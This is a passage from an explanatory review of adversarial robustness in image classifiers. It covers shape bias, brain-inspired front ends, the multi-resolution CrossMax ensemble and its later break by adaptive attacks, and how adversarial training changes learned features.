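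Recent work mostly uses diffusion models to help train a separate classifier, rather than to classify images directly. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on the internal activations of a diffusion model and reports good robustness without adversarial training at that stage. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training, and uses diffusion models to improve that training by supplying extra images and aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of the diffusion model. Robustness rose on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the finished classifier can label an image without a diffusion model. Since this classifier no longer compares explanations of the image, any benefit from the diffusion model has to come through the features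 it learns.

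## Networks trained to match human and primate vision

Every defence is judged against human vision, yet diffusion models learn from photographs without any information about how people see them. Several groups have tried to supply that information by training networks to rely on shape, by copying the visual cortex of monkeys, or by training networks to match people's judgements of which images are alike. "Feature" here means a function of the image, such as the response of a unit in a network or of a neuron in a brain.

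### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced a cue-conflict test to compare how people and networks classify images. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. This gave them 1,280 images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Ten people and four networks each assigned every image to one of 16 classes. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and AlexNet, the most shape-driven of the four networks, 42.9%.

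Networks can do well on ImageNet without recognising shapes. A BagNet, one kind of network in the same experiments, can only use evidence from small patches and can't relate distant parts of the image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, it still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Combining local evidence this way resembles the additive response Jetley and colleagues measured, where diamond stripes counted towards "frog" whatever else was in the picture.

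Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which every photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. On these images, the BagNet's top-five accuracy was 10.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, so the task requires a network to relate distant parts. After training on the stylized images, ResNet-50 classified images by shape 81% of the time in the cue-conflict test. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs gave 76.7%.

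This looks like the more context-dependent use of features that Jetley and colleagues hoped for. Geirhos and colleagues tested the shape-trained network against noise, changes in contrast and similar distortions, but not against adversarial attacks. It did better on almost all of the distortions except blur.

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared four versions of ResNet-50 under attack. One was a network of this kind, which other researchers had trained on Stylized-ImageNet together with noise designed to confuse it. The attack figures are averages over six versions of projected gradient descent, two for each of three norms. The L-infinity budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255, the larger being an eighth of the usual 8/255.

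| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on noise, blur and other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Stylized-ImageNet and noise | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Simulated visual cortex | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

Training with stylised images and noise raised accuracy on corrupted images by nearly 14 points but accuracy under attack by less than one. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but lowered it on corrupted images. This is good evidence that the two kinds of robustness are different. It's weaker evidence about the effect of preferring shape, because the training also included noise, and a network with a stronger preference for shape might do better.

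Across many networks, shape preference and robustness do go together. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 118 networks with budgets of up to 1/255, and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 tests, most of them measures of likeness to human or primate vision. Average scores predicted robustness poorly. Likeness to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and likeness to human behaviour at most 7.1%, with no significant relationship at the two larger budgets. Tests that count how often a network goes by shape were among the best predictors. (Hoak and colleagues' conclusion calls these tests of a preference for texture, but the cue-conflict tests they name give higher scores for choosing shape.)

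The cue-conflict score may be misleading, because it measures shape answers as a share of shape and texture answers combined. Suppose a network names the shape on 20% of the conflict images and the texture on another 20%, which gives it a score of 50%. If training makes it worse at recognising textures, so that it names them on only 5% of the images, its score rises to 80%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

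Something like this may happen in adversarial training. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that adversarial training raises the cue-conflict score more than methods designed to teach shape do. On a revised set of images, adversarial training had no significant effect on which cue a network preferred, and a separate measure of how well networks use each cue showed no improvement for shape or texture. However, the paper validates its revised test partly by the expectation that adversarial training need not affect shape preference, so the test's result is weak evidence for that expectation. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also disputes the original finding that ordinary networks prefer texture. It is therefore unclear how much the link between shape preference and robustness depends on shape.

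### A simulated visual cortex

The simulated visual cortex in the table comes much closer to adversarial training. Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layers of an ordinary network with a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and called the result VOneNet. The model of V1 works in three steps:

1. It passes the image through 512 sets of fixed filters. Each filter responds to light and dark stripes of a certain width and orientation in one part of the image. The researchers drew the widths, orientations and sizes from measurements of real neurons.
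2. Half of the units output their response if it is positive and zero otherwise, like a ReLU. The other half, modelled on what neuroscientists call complex cells, respond to stripes of the right kind wherever the light and dark bands fall.
3. It adds random noise to every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activation. Real neurons vary in about this way when an animal sees the same image repeatedly.

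The later layers then learn from ImageNet as usual. Accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 51.1%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by about as much but reduced clean accuracy by 13.2 points.

Noise can hide gradients, so Dapello and colleagues attacked the whole network and averaged ten gradients at every step. More steps made the attack stronger, and larger perturbation budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero, as expected if the gradients are useful.

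Most of the gain depends on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, to about 20.5%, only four points above the ordinary network's. Noise can help by confusing the attacker, which is worth little, or by changing what the later layers learn. A network trained with noise kept more than half of the gain when the noise was switched off during the attack, so much of the gain comes from what the network learned. Adding noise to an ordinary network's first layers also helped, but less than half as much as the full model of V1.

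*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) offers a geometric explanation of how noise protects a network from attack. With noise, an image produces a cloud of points in activation space instead of a single point. The clouds for an image and its attacked copy overlap, so the later layers often can't tell the two apart. The paper also finds that noise raises accuracy under attack but lowers it on clean inputs, as we would expect if larger clouds also made different images harder to distinguish.

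VOneNet keeps little of its robustness at the usual attack budget of 8/255. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2022) put the V1 model in front of a small network for CIFAR-10 and attacked it at that budget. They also tried a front end built from wavelets, which are standard mathematical filters that pick out patterns at several scales and were not fitted to monkey data. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their three attacks.

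| Network | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model with its noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with plain noise | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary front end, adversarial training | 58.1% | 26.2% |

Adversarial training was nearly three times as robust as the V1 model at almost equal clean accuracy. An accuracy of 9.5% is better than a typical network's zero, but no better than guessing among ten classes. The wavelets did twice as well as the V1 model, which suggests that the robustness doesn't come from fine details of the monkey's visual system. However, the network had only three layers, and a larger one might give different results.

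Even these figures may be too high for the networks with noise. Under AutoAttack, the V1 model kept 27.6% accuracy and the wavelet network 39.8%, well above their accuracy under projected gradient descent. Since AutoAttack includes two versions of projected gradient descent, the randomness was evidently interfering with it. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven VOneNet models because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they blamed on altered or masked gradients. They suspected that earlier figures overestimated the models' robustness. The failed runs don't show whether the models are robust, but Su and Kempe's results support the suspicion. A later multi-resolution ensemble, also inspired by biology, met with similar doubts about its gradients.

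### Fitting a network to recordings

Object recognition in primates depends heavily on the inferior temporal cortex (IT), several stages beyond V1. Its neurons respond to complex things such as faces and hands. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from IT in six macaques. They then adjusted all the weights of a network to make one layer's responses to images more like those of the neurons, while the network kept learning to recognise objects.

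The more closely a network matched IT, the more its answers resembled people's and the better it resisted attack. The improvement carried over to pictures of a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. That is a serious limit for a defence, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and recording from monkeys is slow. It also suggests the networks learned something about particular objects rather than a generally better way of using features. A fair comparison with adversarial training would need the kind of retest Su and Kempe gave VOneNet, at the usual budget and with matched clean accuracy.

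Similar gains have appeared with data from mice and humans. Dapello, Marques and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained a network to respond more like recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The network became more robust to noise and to white-box attacks on small greyscale photographs. In a 2026 conference abstract, Shao, Ren and colleagues cite recent work in which fitting networks to human neural data improved adversarial robustness, and ask what mechanism could be responsible. The mechanism could be anything that makes a network respond less sharply to small changes, including the noise and smoothness of biological data.

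### Fitting a network to people's judgements

Asking people which images look alike is much easier than recording from their neurons. In a common task, a person sees three photographs and picks the odd one out. Someone who sees a dog, a wolf and a truck will pick the truck, so the dog and the wolf should lie closer to each other in activation space than to the truck.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a way to use such judgements at scale. The researchers first trained a teacher network to imitate people's judgements, then adjusted large pretrained networks to copy the teacher's pattern of similarities. The pattern covers both fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, and coarse ones, such as between animals and vehicles. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements more closely and performed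 better on photographs unlike those in their training data.

That second benefit is robustness to a change in the kind of photograph, and there is reason to doubt that it will bring robustness to attack. According to Wang, Gao and Qi, a robust classifier has to agree with the human judge about which inputs are close. But people make these similarity judgements about pairs of different photographs, while an attack concerns a photograph and a nearly identical copy. A network can arrange all the original photographs as people would and still place the copy far from its original.

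A designer could add such pairs to the training data, labelled as close together. The most useful pairs would be those the network currently places farthest apart. Finding them means attacking the network during training, which would make the method a form of adversarial training.

The correlations give little reason to expect that behaving more like humans in general makes a network more robust. In the comparison by Hoak and colleagues, scores on many of the behavioural tests correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets. Adversarial training may explain part of this, since it can make a network worse at recognising corrupted images, which people recognise easily.

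### Does likeness cause robustness?

Dapello, Marques and colleagues developed VOneNet after finding that networks whose units better predicted the responses of neurons in V1 were more accurate under weak attacks. Across 30 networks, compared against the responses of 102 V1 neurons to 450 images, the correlation was 0.85. It was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

Those three networks suggest the opposite explanation, that training for robustness makes a network more like a brain. They predicted the V1 neurons better than any of the other 27 did, although nobody had trained them on neural data. Adversarial training makes networks more humanlike in other ways too. It raises the cue-conflict score and makes gradients more readable. Displayed as a picture, the gradient of an ordinary network usually looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained network tends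 to follow the outlines of the object. All of these traits could be consequences of robustness, in which case copying them need not make a network robust.

Experiments that directly change how closely a network resembles the brain are better evidence, and their results are mixed. Fitting networks to IT made them more robust. But the versions of VOneNet with and without noise predicted V1 about equally well, even though their accuracies under attack differed by 30.6 percentage points. So resembling V1, at least as this test measures it, is not enough to make a network robust.

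Likeness and robustness could also have a common cause. Hoak and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Subramanian and colleagues that traces both shape preference and adversarial robustness to the scale of detail a network uses to recognise objects. A network that relies on coarser detail would depend less on fine texture and might be harder to fool with faint patterns. This explanation is plausible, but removing fine detail alone is not a good defence. When Dapello, Marques and colleagues removed VOneNet's filters for fine stripes, accuracy under attack fell by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.7.

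### How robust are people and monkeys?

All of this depends on primate vision being robust, which researchers have tested much less than the robustness of networks. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool a group of networks, then showed people each image for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people's answers slightly less accurate too. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked people which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

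The effects were small, and choosing the more catlike of two pictures is different from mistaking a vase for a cat. Still, the results suggest that people respond slightly to some of the same patterns as networks. This fits Springer and colleagues' proposal that many non-robust features are fragments of things people recognise.

However, the attackers in these experiments had no access to a person's gradients, so they made the images for networks and relied on the effect transferring to people. A white-box attack, which uses the target network's own gradients, usually does far more damage than one transferred from another network. Nobody knows how people would fare against an equivalent attack, and an estimated human ceiling on CIFAR-10, discussed later, has the same limitation.

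Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to a white-box attack by targeting neurons in a monkey. They placed electrodes in a macaque's IT and measured how far the response at each recording site could move:

sensitivity = average over images of the largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, divided by σ.

Here r is the number of spikes at the site shortly after the image appears, δ is a perturbation with a bounded L2 norm, and σ is how much r normally varies from one image to another. A value of 1 means the attack changes the response as much as a typical change of image does. The same formula works for a unit in a network, so the site and the unit can be compared.

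To find effective perturbations, Guo and colleagues used a network as a stand-in for the monkey. They fitted it to the recordings, attacked it with projected gradient descent, showed the attacked images to the monkey, and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this over six days. With perturbations limited to a length of 1, the attacks became 2.7 times as effective between the second day and the sixth. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each colour value by less than one step out of 255 on average.

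The 21 recording sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units in the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The comparison also favours the monkey, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients while those on the monkey used an imperfect model. The neurons' true sensitivity can therefore only be higher than measured.

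Small perturbations could reverse a site's preferences. Guo and colleagues took images from the category that a site responded to least and altered them to raise its response. Across 17 sites, perturbations with an average length of 4 were enough to match the response to the site's preferred category. On a photograph of that size, a length of 4 is under three steps per value. At a length of 10, the sites fired at 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered images usually didn't look like members of the preferred category.

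Guo and colleagues conclude that copying the neural representations of primates may not make networks robust. That seems right for copying the responses of single IT neurons, since single units in adversarially trained networks are already at least as robust. The conclusion would also help explain why fitting networks to brain recordings has produced modest gains. To model the monkey's neurons, Guo and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network, which was the best starting model they found.

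The experiment doesn't show that the monkey was fooled. The monkey only had to look at the images, not identify what was in them, and each attack targeted a single site. A decision presumably depends on thousands of neurons, and an attack that changes one neuron's response may leave most of the others unchanged. An attack on the decision would change many neurons' responses slightly in a coordinated way, and these small changes can add up, as they do in a neural network.

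Two explanations could reconcile sensitive neurons with apparently stable human vision. Later stages of the brain might combine the neurons' responses so that disturbances to a few of them don't matter, or use information that arrives after the first brief glimpse. Primates' robustness would then lie in how they use their features, as Jetley and colleagues would expect, and networks fitted to IT would be modelled on the wrong stage. Alternatively, people might be far easier to fool than anyone has yet shown. No one has been able to attack a whole human decision the way Guo and colleagues attacked a single site. An experiment could begin to distinguish these explanations by attacking a model of many IT sites at once, then showing a monkey the resulting images and having it identify them.

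## A multi-resolution ensemble and its re-evaluation

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) imitated eye movements in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their classifier takes several blurred and shifted copies of an image at once and combines predictions from many of its layers. They reported that it rivalled the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. By February 2025, an adaptive attack had reduced the robust accuracy of one version to 11% on CIFAR-10.

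### Twelve numbers per pixel

Human eyes constantly make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. The smallest are about two arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree), and the centre of the eye can resolve about one arcminute, so even these jumps move the image by at least one "pixel". Microsaccades are usually explained as refreshing the light-sensitive cells, which stops the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that they also make vision robust. Larger eye movements shift an object between the sharp centre of vision and its blurry edges, so the brain sees the object at several levels of detail.

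To imitate this, the network receives four copies of each CIFAR photograph. One has the full 32 × 32 pixels, and the others are shrunk to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side and enlarged back to full size. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. The network classifies all four together, as a single image with twelve numbers per pixel instead of three.

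The coarse copies weaken some attacks. In the 4 × 4 copy, each value is roughly an average over 64 pixels. If an attacker randomly raises or lowers each pixel by 8/255, the average typically changes by only 1/255. But if all 64 pixels change in the same direction, the average changes by the full 8/255, so a smooth pattern survives the shrinking. Jetley and colleagues had already found that an attack confined to such patterns remained just as effective against a network that shrinks its images. An attacker can also exploit the full-resolution copy, which remains in the stack.

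### Labels from the middle of the network

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan froze the weights of ResNet152, an ordinary 152-layer network, and trained a linear classifier on the activations at each of many layers. They attacked the network's final output with perturbations of up to 8/255. The final label changed, but the classifiers at most earlier layers still gave the original one. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers.

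Attacks on other layers were similarly local. An attack on an early layer reduced the accuracy of that layer's classifier to zero but left the middle and late classifiers mostly intact, and attacks on middle layers spared the early and late classifiers.

These measurements show that an attack designed for one layer rarely fools the rest. An attacker who knows that the defense uses all the layers will design a perturbation to fool all of them, and the measurements don't show how large that perturbation has to be.

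### How CrossMax combines the scores

Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker win by fooling one layer very strongly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead used a rule they call CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that one extravagant bid doesn't set the price. It has three steps:

1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
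2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the members. When the members are layers of one network, which differ in quality, take a high-ranking score instead, such as the third highest.

Here is an invented case with three members looking at a photograph of a dog, where an attacker has fooled the third.

| | Dog | Frog | Truck |
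|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, raw scores | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 2, raw scores | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Member 3, raw scores | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Average of the raw scores | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Member 1, after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Member 2, after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Member 3, after steps 1 and 2 | −14 | 0 | −11 |
| CrossMax result (median) | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Averaging the members' outputs classifies the dog as a frog, while CrossMax still classifies it as a dog. To change the CrossMax result, the attacker would have to fool a second member.

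A plain median of the raw scores would also choose "dog" here, so the example doesn't show why the subtractions matter. With an ensemble of ten small networks and a budget of 4/255, the two subtractions together raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 22%. Doing only step 2, or doing it before step 1, gave 0%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that step 2 rewards a class for consistent support across members, though they call it less intuitive. It has odd effects, such as putting "truck" ahead of "frog" in the table although no member favours trucks.

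### The claimed robustness

For their main results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan briefly fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152 on stacked CIFAR images. A low learning rate was essential, because higher rates gave good clean accuracy without the robustness. A "self-ensemble" applies CrossMax to the layers of one such network, and the strongest version applies CrossMax again to three self-ensembles. They also tried light adversarial training with the one-step fast gradient sign method.

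They tested these models at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which runs two gradient attacks one after the other. The table gives the robust accuracy they reported and the accuracy listed after both attacks.

| Dataset and model | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | After both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, multi-resolution network | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
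| CIFAR-10, self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| The same with adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |
| CIFAR-100, multi-resolution network | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100, self-ensemble | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| The same with adversarial training | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% |

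The best models on RobustBench at the time had robust accuracies of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. By the reported figures, the new defence, without adversarial training, came close to the best model on CIFAR-10 and beat the best on CIFAR-100 by more than five points.

The last two columns should match if an image counts as robust only when every attack fails on it. The reported figures appear to come from feeding the finished adversarial images back into the network, which then draws new noise and classifies some of them correctly again. This is a defensible way to score a randomised network, since an attacker can't choose the noise, but the attacker can often try again. By the stricter count, the CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training falls below the leaderboard's best, and the adversarially trained model is about level with it.

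The CIFAR-10 figures for ResNet152 also come from only 128 test images, which gives a standard error of about four points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the method as needing no extra data, but these networks were pretrained on ImageNet. A smaller network they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had a reported robust accuracy of 64.06%, or 44.53% after both attacks, so the apparent robustness didn't depend on ImageNet alone.

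To check for gradient masking, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average in a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that it would have collapsed if masking were responsible for the robustness. But the model still had the random noise and shifts, as well as the effect of adversarial training.

### Perturbations that look like something

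The most striking evidence was that attacks on the multi-resolution network produced recognisable shapes, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. To turn a pear into an apple, the attack added an edge that divided the pear into two apples. To turn a cloud into a mountain, it added a dark outline and kept the white as snow. Starting from a plain grey square, gradient descent produced pictures that both people and an ordinary network could recognise as an apple or a girl.

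Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as support for their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if adversarial attacks on it typically make sense to people. The idea is appealing because if an attack can get an image classified as an apple only by drawing an apple in it, the network recognizes apples more or less as people do.

However, an attack that draws an apple shows only that this route exists, and a fainter pattern might work as well. The pear and the cloud came from attacks with a limit of 128/255, sixteen times the usual budget. (Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed successful attacks from their robustness tests with changes a person could make sense of, such as a stem that made a crab look like a mushroom.)

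Another experiment in the same paper weakens the argument further. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary, non-robust classifiers with a perturbation built as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, applying random noise and shifts during the search. These attacks also produced recognisable pictures. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) develops this into a method for generating images and concludes that classifiers retain much of the information needed for this. Readable pictures can therefore come from the search method, even when the network is easy to fool. The multi-resolution defence builds multiple resolutions, noise and shifts into the network, so any gradient attack on it passes through them.

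### The attack, its bug and the correction

Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a poster at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop. In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that it was not robust. They attributed its apparent robustness to severe gradient masking caused by its randomness and ensembling, and their adaptive attack reduced its robust accuracy to nearly zero.

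The invented scores show one way CrossMax can mislead an attack. As long as members 1 and 2 both rank "dog" first, the final "dog" score is exactly 0, so its gradient is zero. The final "frog" score depends only on member 2. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to fool member 2 but not member 1. With dozens of layers and new noise on every run, the layer that matters can change from one step to the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this effect as an advantage of the rule. It makes adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients without making them rarer.

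The attack had a serious bug, though. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that it ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph. The limit therefore grew by 8/255 per round and could reach 160/255. In Fort's replication, perturbations reached about 30/255 by the fourth round. One example from the attackers' code reached 83/255, which is plainly visible. The attackers quickly acknowledged the mistake.

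They corrected the attack and published a revised evaluation in February 2025. Within the proper budget, the corrected attack reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures replace the earlier ones, but they apply to a model trained with the defence's public code, and that model was weaker than the best ensembles in the original paper.

Fort's own test used a stronger model, a self-ensemble of all 54 layers he could read from ResNet152. With a correctly bounded adaptive attack, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. If that means a little over 20%, it is less than half the 46.29% originally reported for a self-ensemble on that dataset. The two sides disagree about how much robustness is left, but both adaptive results are far below the original claim.

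Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count against the network, because a person would change the label too. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two photographs altered within the 8/255 budget and gave them a few classes to choose from. They mostly saw the attacked house as a road and the attacked sea as a mountain, just as the network did.

This is a reasonable point about CIFAR's tiny photographs, but two examples aren't enough to estimate how often it happens. The note doesn't report how the audience labelled the unaltered photographs or a random sample of successful attacks. The point would explain away the corrected results only if most of those attacks fooled people as well.

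*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can break published defences by themselves, includes the multi-resolution ensemble and the network that Min and Vidal designed to keep its features separate.

### Why the resemblance to the eye proved little

The corrected attack refutes the claim that this design, without adversarial training, makes an ordinary network about as robust as the best adversarially trained ones. It also weakens the case for treating readable perturbations as evidence of robustness, since the defence had them and still failed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had suggested that because humanlike changes made a network robust, we should doubt that human vision has adversarial examples of its own. The corrected attack removes most of the support for that argument.

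The corrected attack doesn't refute the measurements of the layers. An attack aimed at a network's final output still leaves most earlier layers' predictions correct, so comparing those predictions with the output could help detect attackers who don't know about the check. The 14% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is also well above the near-zero accuracy of an ordinary network under attack, so the design may provide some robustness.

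In a sense, CrossMax was an attempt at the more insightful use of features that Jetley and colleagues wanted. Early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to whole objects, and CrossMax requires more than one layer to support a label. Capsule networks also relied on agreement, which an attacker could produce in both cases, and they too looked much stronger before someone attacked the votes directly.

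Even if the analogy with the eye is correct, it is little evidence that the defence works. The borrowed parts (noise, shifts and a constantly changing view) also disturb an attacker's gradients, so the failure of a standard attack doesn't show that they improved the network's decisions. Dapello and colleagues partly separated these two effects in their simulated visual cortex by training with noise and switching it off during the attack. The same test here, with a plain average in place of CrossMax, would show how much of the remaining robustness the network had learned.

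## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

The multi-resolution ensemble failed to match networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. This method changes only a network's weights, not its architecture, so its gains must come from which features the network computes and how it combines them. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Training on the worst case

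Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, x and y for a training image and its label, and S for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner problem is the attack and the outer one is the training. Neither has an exact solution in practice, so the training loop approximates both:

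1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image by projected gradient descent, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the attacked images, and adjust the weights.
4. Go back to step 1. The weights have changed, so the old perturbations are out of date and the next batch needs new ones.

If the loss is small at the true worst case, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on those images. This guarantee fails if step 2 misses the worst case. Mądry and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because the losses from different starting points were so similar. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images.

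Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in forward passes, where one pass is the work of classifying an image once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three passes per image. An adversarial training step takes about 27 when it uses ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, which balances clean against robust accuracy.

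### Removing a faint mixture from each neuron

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains what adversarial training changes inside a network trained on synthetic data. Each input is a combination of a few patterns, drawn from a set of d perpendicular ones, plus noise. Each pattern counts for or against the positive class in proportion to its strength, and the label is the sign of the total. The network has one layer of hidden neurons with thresholds.

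They proved that ordinary training turns many of the neurons towards a single pattern each, but leaves a faint trace of all the others:

weights of a neuron ≈ M₁ + (k/d) · (± M₂ ± M₃ ± … ± M_d).

M₁ is the neuron's own pattern, k is roughly the number of patterns in an input, and the signs depend on which class each pattern supports. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture.

Suppose there are 3,072 patterns and each image contains 30 of them at a strength of 0.18, which gives the image a length of 1. The proofs leave some constants unstated, and this example sets them to 1. Each trace has a weight of about 0.01. On an ordinary image, the traces partly cancel and shift a neuron by about 0.01. An attacker can add or subtract 0.0009 of every pattern, choosing each sign to favor the wrong class. This perturbation has a length of 0.05, but the traces all push in the same direction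 and shift each neuron by 0.027. Together, the 30 active neurons shift the class score by 0.81. This changes the label, because a typical score is about 0.5 when each neuron has a threshold of 0.09. Without the traces, the best attack of that length shifts the score by 0.27, which is too little to change the label.

The mixture forms because each training step moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and the signed sum of all the patterns correlates with the label. Ordinary images barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training does not remove it. It would build up even in neurons that started out with pure patterns. The effect is closer to the averaging in the ten-cluster network, except that here each neuron still has one dominant pattern. It is not interference from superposition, because the patterns are perpendicular.

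Attacked images do activate the mixture, so adversarial training removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training against a simple one-step attack makes the network robust to every perturbation within the budget, while changing the weights by only a tiny fraction of their total size. The proved advantage is fairly small, however, because the perturbation that the robust network withstands is larger than the one that fools the ordinary network by a factor that grows only as a small power of k.

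To see whether real networks behave this way, they trained AlexNet and a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, continued with adversarial training, and compared each neuron's weights before and after. Most neurons kept nearly the same direction. This supports the idea that adversarial training makes small corrections, though a network that starts from trained weights may stay close to them because training changes weights in small steps. Adversarial training raised the ResNet's robust accuracy against an L2 attack from 0% to over 42%, but its clean accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%. The theory doesn't explain this fall, since removing the mixture barely lowers accuracy on the invented data.

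### Reading the image back from the activations

Adversarial training also changes what a network's activations reveal about an image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the activations just before the class scores, R(x). They took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of the first until its activations matched those of the second:

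minimise over δ the length of R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂).

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the resulting image still looked like the first photograph, although it produced nearly the same activations as the second. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the image resembled the second photograph. This also worked when starting from random noise, and for kinds of objects that were not in the training set.

They then limited how far the first photograph could change. A small change was enough for the ordinary network's activations to match the target, but the robust network's could not come close until the limit was far larger than the one used in training. The robust network was trained only to keep its labels the same under tiny perturbations, so this effect is surprisingly broad.

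Individual units also became easier to interpret. When Engstrom and colleagues adjusted an image to activate one unit of a robust network as strongly as possible, recognisable things appeared, such as insect legs or a long fish. The test photographs that most activated the unit showed the same thing. For an ordinary network, the procedure mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to people.

Work on the multi-resolution ensemble showed that readable pictures can come from the search method, even when a network is easy to fool. The search method is a less likely explanation for Engstrom and colleagues' results, because they used the same plain gradient descent on both networks and only the robust one gave readable pictures.

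### Better use or fewer features?

Allen-Zhu and Li state that adversarial training purifies the features a network already has, without learning new ones or removing old ones. By "feature" they mean a neuron's weights, and on that definition the trained network uses its features better. Jetley, Lord and Torr treat a feature as a direction in image space. On that definition the network has dropped one feature, the direction of the mixture, and kept the others.

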